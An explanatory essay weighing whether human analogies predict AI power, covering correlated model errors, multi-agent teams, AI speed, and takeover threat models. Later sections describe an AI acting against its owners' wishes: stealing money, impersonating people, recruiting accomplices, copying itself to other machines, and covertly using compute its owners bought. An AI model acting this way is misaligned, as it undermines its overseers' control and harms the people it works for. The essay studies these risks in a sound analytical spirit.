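In mathematics, a team needs only one member to find a correct proof, because the others can check it. Many other questions have no such test. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave 15 models a set of multiple-choice questions, and at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. But a majority vote picked the right answer only 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

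Agreement between minds that make the same mistakes adds little evidence. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a standard formula to measure this. If there are *N* answers and each pair correlates at *r*, together they are worth

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, provides realistic values of *r*. Three models from different companies estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and their errors correlated at 0.77. Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The formula then gives these results:

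| Number of forecasters | Independent forecasters they are worth if *r* = 0.2 | If *r* = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.3 |

A million forecasters whose errors correlated at 0.77 would be worth barely more than one. But the comparison with people is rough. The human range comes from earlier research, and some of the correlation comes from the events themselves, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something very unlikely happens. Spiro also used models that are now old, but newer models may not be more varied, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their mistakes.

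Discussion may not help either. Bertalanič and Fortuna had up to thirty copies of small models debate their answers. On a hard multiple-choice test, thirty copies gave no more variety of answers than one. On arithmetic problems, thirty copies were worth about six independent ones when they worked separately, but only 1.8 when they debated. This lack of variety does harm when the shared answer is wrong, because all the copies then make the same mistake. Of the remedies that Bertalanič and Fortuna tried, only mixing different models raised the limit on variety.

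Copying therefore helps most where someone can check the answer, and much less where success depends on judgement, as in much of politics and business.

### Getting copies to work together

Teams of agents also have some of the problems of human organisations. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 set-ups. The best team did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but one kind of team did 70% worse on a planning task in which each step depended on the last. When agents worked separately and nobody checked the results, errors multiplied about four times as much as when a central agent reviewed the work.

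Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total computing power as a single agent, so each team member had less. That is a fair way to compare forms of organisation, but it understates the benefit of copying a useful system, because its owner can buy more computers to run the copies.

Adding members can make a team less efficient. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), most teams finished more tasks in total when the number of agents rose from 10 to 20, but the efficiency of agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2%. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), performance rose and then fell as copies of one model were added, while the cost grew with the square of the number of copies.

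Engineers are finding ways around some of these problems. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, ran hundreds of coding agents on one project for weeks. At first all the agents had equal status, and they delayed one another and avoided risky work, according to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026). Cursor then divided them into planners, which created tasks, and workers, which carried them out. The reorganized agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines of code in about a week. The peak rate of changes later rose from about 1,000 an hour to about 1,000 a second, which Cursor says required a new system to track them.

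No human company could make 1,000 changes a second to one product. But the agents were organized in a hierarchy, as human companies are, and they still needed to know what counted as success. An engineer at Anthropic who ran teams of Claude agents warns that the automatic test of their work has to be nearly perfect. Otherwise they will solve the wrong problem, and a larger team would do so faster.

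### Thinking faster than the world moves

Amodei expects powerful AI to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. How much this helps depends on how much of a job is thinking. A research programme of ten three-month experiments, with a month of thought before each, would take 40 months. Thinking 100 times as fast would cut this to just over 30 months, because the experiments would still take as long as before.

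Copies can help if the experiments don't depend on one another. Ten copies with ten laboratories could run them all at once and finish in about three months. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries in biology are independent enough to work on at the same time. If he is right, the number of copies matters more in biology than their speed, and the number of laboratories may matter more than either.

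Slow institutions also delay an AI that needs their approval, because it has to wait for a court ruling or a building permit like anyone else. They offer less protection against an AI that can act without permission, which has an advantage over people who need it. If a government takes six months to agree on new rules for online trading, a fast system can complete millions of trades before the rules come into force.

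### Temperament, ambition and length of life

In many stories about failed geniuses, the cause is their personality: Sidis wanted to be left alone, and Trevithick kept starting new projects. Such traits need not accompany ability, and an AI would not have to share them. Developers can train a system to be patient or persuasive. Current systems can be persuasive in short conversations, but they have been easy to exploit when running shops, so good social judgement does not come automatically with other skills.

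Cegłowski's example of modest aims is a former roommate, the cleverest person he had ever met, who spent his time smoking cannabis and playing World of Warcraft. An AI might likewise use its persuasive powers only to get people to bring it brownies. MIRI replies that nobody makes money from a system like that. Companies want AI that solves more problems more quickly, and it is easier to tell a program to achieve as much as possible than to define a sensible amount of laziness.

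MIRI was right about what companies would want but wrong about how easily they would get it. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, asked Claude to work on the problem and, after more than 600 failed attempts, urged it to have faith in itself. Claude answered, "That's not a confidence problem I can fix by believing harder." Sumner insisted, and the next session produced the result about the zeros. According to Inc. Russia, Anthropic noticed that its models, like humans, tend to give up in advance on problems that have defeated many people.

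The same thing happened when Anthropic researchers used Claude to look for weaknesses in encryption. Willison (2026) quotes one of their prompts, in which they complain that the models think the problem is impossible "so they don't try".

Like Cegłowski's roommate, these systems had more ability than they used. But a few sentences of encouragement changed that, and the ambition came from the people in charge. An AI's lack of ambition is therefore little protection if its owner is ambitious. The company can give the same model new instructions or train a different version, which nobody could do with Perelman, who didn't want a prestigious job.

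An AI's motives may resemble neither the roommate's nor those of a machine with a single fixed goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motives and personalities from the text they are first trained on, and that later training mostly selects among them. He thinks their behaviour is hard to predict from theory, which is a reason to distrust confident claims in either direction.

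Von Neumann's skills were lost when he died at 53, whereas a company can store a trained model indefinitely and run it again whenever it likes. But companies regularly replace their models, and the replacement gets the old model's job without necessarily having its aims. Current AI systems therefore lack the kind of continuity that a politician has when building up support over thirty years.

### Having no body and no legal rights

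MIRI thinks an internet connection can do most of what a body does in a modern economy. A program with internet access can trade shares, make phone calls, rent computers and hire staff. Amodei adds that an AI could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or help build robots. People also do a lot of work for others they have never met.

All of these activities except taking control of machines normally require an account in the name of a person or company. An AI cannot own property or sign a contract in its own right, so someone else must legally own whatever it earns. Andon Labs could have stopped Luna, the AI shop manager, from spending money by cancelling its credit card.

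The lack of legal rights is a serious weakness for an AI acting against its owners' wishes. It could still get around the law by stealing money, impersonating someone or finding a willing accomplice, as human criminals do, but banks could then freeze its accounts and accomplices could betray it. If the owners approve of its actions, however, its lack of legal rights hardly matters, because they can use their own rights on its behalf.

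People can also find the data centre an AI runs in, enter it and cut its power, whereas Einstein could walk away from people who wanted to stop him. A program can try to copy itself to other computers, but it would still need hardware that belongs to someone.

### People and chimpanzees

People who reject the comparison with geniuses often prefer to compare species. Chimpanzees are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on what people decide. On this view, if a moderate difference in brains made people so powerful, a machine with a larger advantage would be even more powerful.

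But people did not do this with brains alone. One person without tools or training would be no match for a group of chimpanzees. People gained their advantage over many generations, each learning from the last and adding a little. When Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition became trapped in the ice in the 1840s, all 129 men died in a region where Inuit families had lived for centuries. The sailors had brains as good as anybody's, but they didn't know how to hunt, dress and build shelter there as the Inuit did.

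Cegłowski uses the castaways in the television comedy *Gilligan's Island* to make the same point. They include a brilliant professor who can make a radio out of coconuts, but they can't build a boat. He says Intel's best chip designers would need centuries to make a microchip if they were stranded on a desert island.

Shared knowledge is the part of the comparison that best applies to AI. Unlike the castaways, a model begins with much of what people have written down. MIRI expects that when one copy learns something, it will be able to share it with all the others at once. Current systems do this only partly. The agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem had to send each other millions of messages, much as human colleagues do, and making a skill permanent usually requires more training. This is still much faster than raising and educating a new generation.

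Other parts of the comparison do not apply to AI. People design AI systems, test them before release, and write the laws they operate under, none of which chimpanzees did for people. AI systems now depend on people for electricity and spare parts, but people never depended on chimpanzees in this way. People can also use one AI to guard against another, whereas chimpanzees could not get help from friendly humans against hostile ones.

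The comparison does contain a useful warning that people could lose control to AI even if it had no wish to take it. People have harmed chimpanzees largely by clearing forests for farms and timber, without any plan to defeat them. In a fable by Gwern, worms in a manure heap debate whether any creature could be much more capable than a worm. The sceptical worm says that extra neurons would bring smaller and smaller benefits. A week later, builders flatten the heap and cover it with asphalt. The fable illustrates the danger but isn't evidence that AI would treat people this way.

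### Firms and states

Large organisations are a more familiar example of something that can do what no individual can. The employees of an aircraft manufacturer together know far more about aircraft than any one of them does. The writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern criticises, cites the fact that corporations have not set off a runaway increase in intelligence as a reason to doubt that AI will. One could make a similar argument about power, since thousands of companies are more capable than any person and most still obey the law.

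Several features of firms carry over to AI. A firm can pursue a simple goal, such as profit, through very complicated plans. It can outlive its founders and hire people who have never met its owners. Firms also show that people can use something more capable than themselves if courts, competitors and tax inspectors keep it in check.

But a firm consists of people who can refuse an order, resign or tell a journalist, which limits what its managers can do. Copies of an AI might all obey the same instruction. A firm also can't duplicate its best engineer, and it has to pay new employees who may take months to become useful. Companies are therefore weak evidence about a system that could double its workforce by renting more computers. Naam is right that being superhuman does not automatically lead to runaway growth, but some of the things that slow a company's growth would not slow an AI's.

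Other historical examples are less reassuring. The East India Company, a business with its own army, came to rule much of India. Some states have used better weapons and organisation to conquer neighbours who were individually just as intelligent. MIRI argues that even small technological advantages have often decided conflicts between groups of people. If AI gave one group such an advantage, that group could gain power over others even if the AI had no aims of its own.

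A state has things that no AI now has, including territory, taxes, and people who will fight for it. An AI working for a government could use these, but the comparison would then be more about the government's power than the AI's.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" combines the comparisons of AI with geniuses and with states. In his later essay, he asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people appearing around 2027, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner or statesman and able to take ten mental steps for every one that anybody else takes. He thinks a national security adviser would call this perhaps the most serious threat ever, and that such a country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

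Amodei's "country of geniuses" is a better comparison than a single genius because it accounts for how many copies of an AI there are and how fast they work. Large groups of copies can already work on one problem, as the teams that worked on the Navier–Stokes equations and the zeta function show. The comparison also raises the right questions, such as what the geniuses want and who gives them orders. Amodei says the analogy is "not perfect", because the geniuses could be anything from completely obedient to very strange in their motives.

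The word "country" also suggests things that a data centre would lack. A country can feed itself or trade for food, and it can defend its borders, whereas a data centre stands on another country's land, uses its electricity, and can be entered by its police. Most of the 50 million copies would also be busy answering customers and writing software for the companies that pay for them. Any copy that worked on something else would use computing power that somebody had bought for another purpose, and the owners would notice if many copies did this, though they might not notice a few.

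"Geniuses" is misleading too. Fifty million brilliant people would have different educations, loyalties and blind spots, so some would notice errors that others missed, and some would object to a bad plan. Fifty million copies of one model could all miss the same error, and an outsider who found a way to deceive one copy might be able to deceive them all. This would make the country easier to attack than its size suggests. If the shared flaw were in the copies' motives, the country would also be more dangerous to its owners, because there might be no dissenters to warn them.

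### How to use human comparisons

A comparison with people is only as good as the mechanism behind it. Saying that an AI would be "like von Neumann" does not explain how it would gain influence. Saying that officials would keep asking for its advice because it solved problems nobody else could solve does, and someone can then find out whether officials ask for its advice and whether they follow it. Each of the comparisons above suggests something similar to check:

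| Comparison | Supposed source of power | What to check in AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| A genius and an ordinary person | Better reasoning wins trust and office | Do people give the system more authority when it reasons better? |
| People and chimpanzees | Shared knowledge grows over time | How much of what one copy learns reaches the others, and how fast? |
| A firm and an individual | Many workers divide up a job | Does adding copies still improve the result? |
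| A country and its rivals | It has its own money, land and defences | Can the system pay for its computers and keep them running if its owners object? |

The answers can change as engineers improve the systems. In early 2026, Cursor's agents worked badly as a team of equals but well in a hierarchy, even though the agents themselves had not changed. A test of one model in one arrangement is therefore weak evidence about the next model or arrangement.

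It is also risky to assume that an AI with one human ability has the others that usually accompany it in people. If a woman has proved a famous theorem, we can safely assume that she can count the chairs in a room and will remember tomorrow what she did today. These assumptions work because she is human, and they may fail for a machine with what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence". Someone who wants to know whether an AI can negotiate, keep a secret or run a budget has to test each ability separately.

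AI's failures may also be unfamiliar. A bank with 10,000 human loan officers can expect a few bad decisions every day, for many different reasons. If it replaced them with copies of one model, it might have almost no bad decisions for months, and then thousands in one morning because every copy made the same error on a new kind of application.
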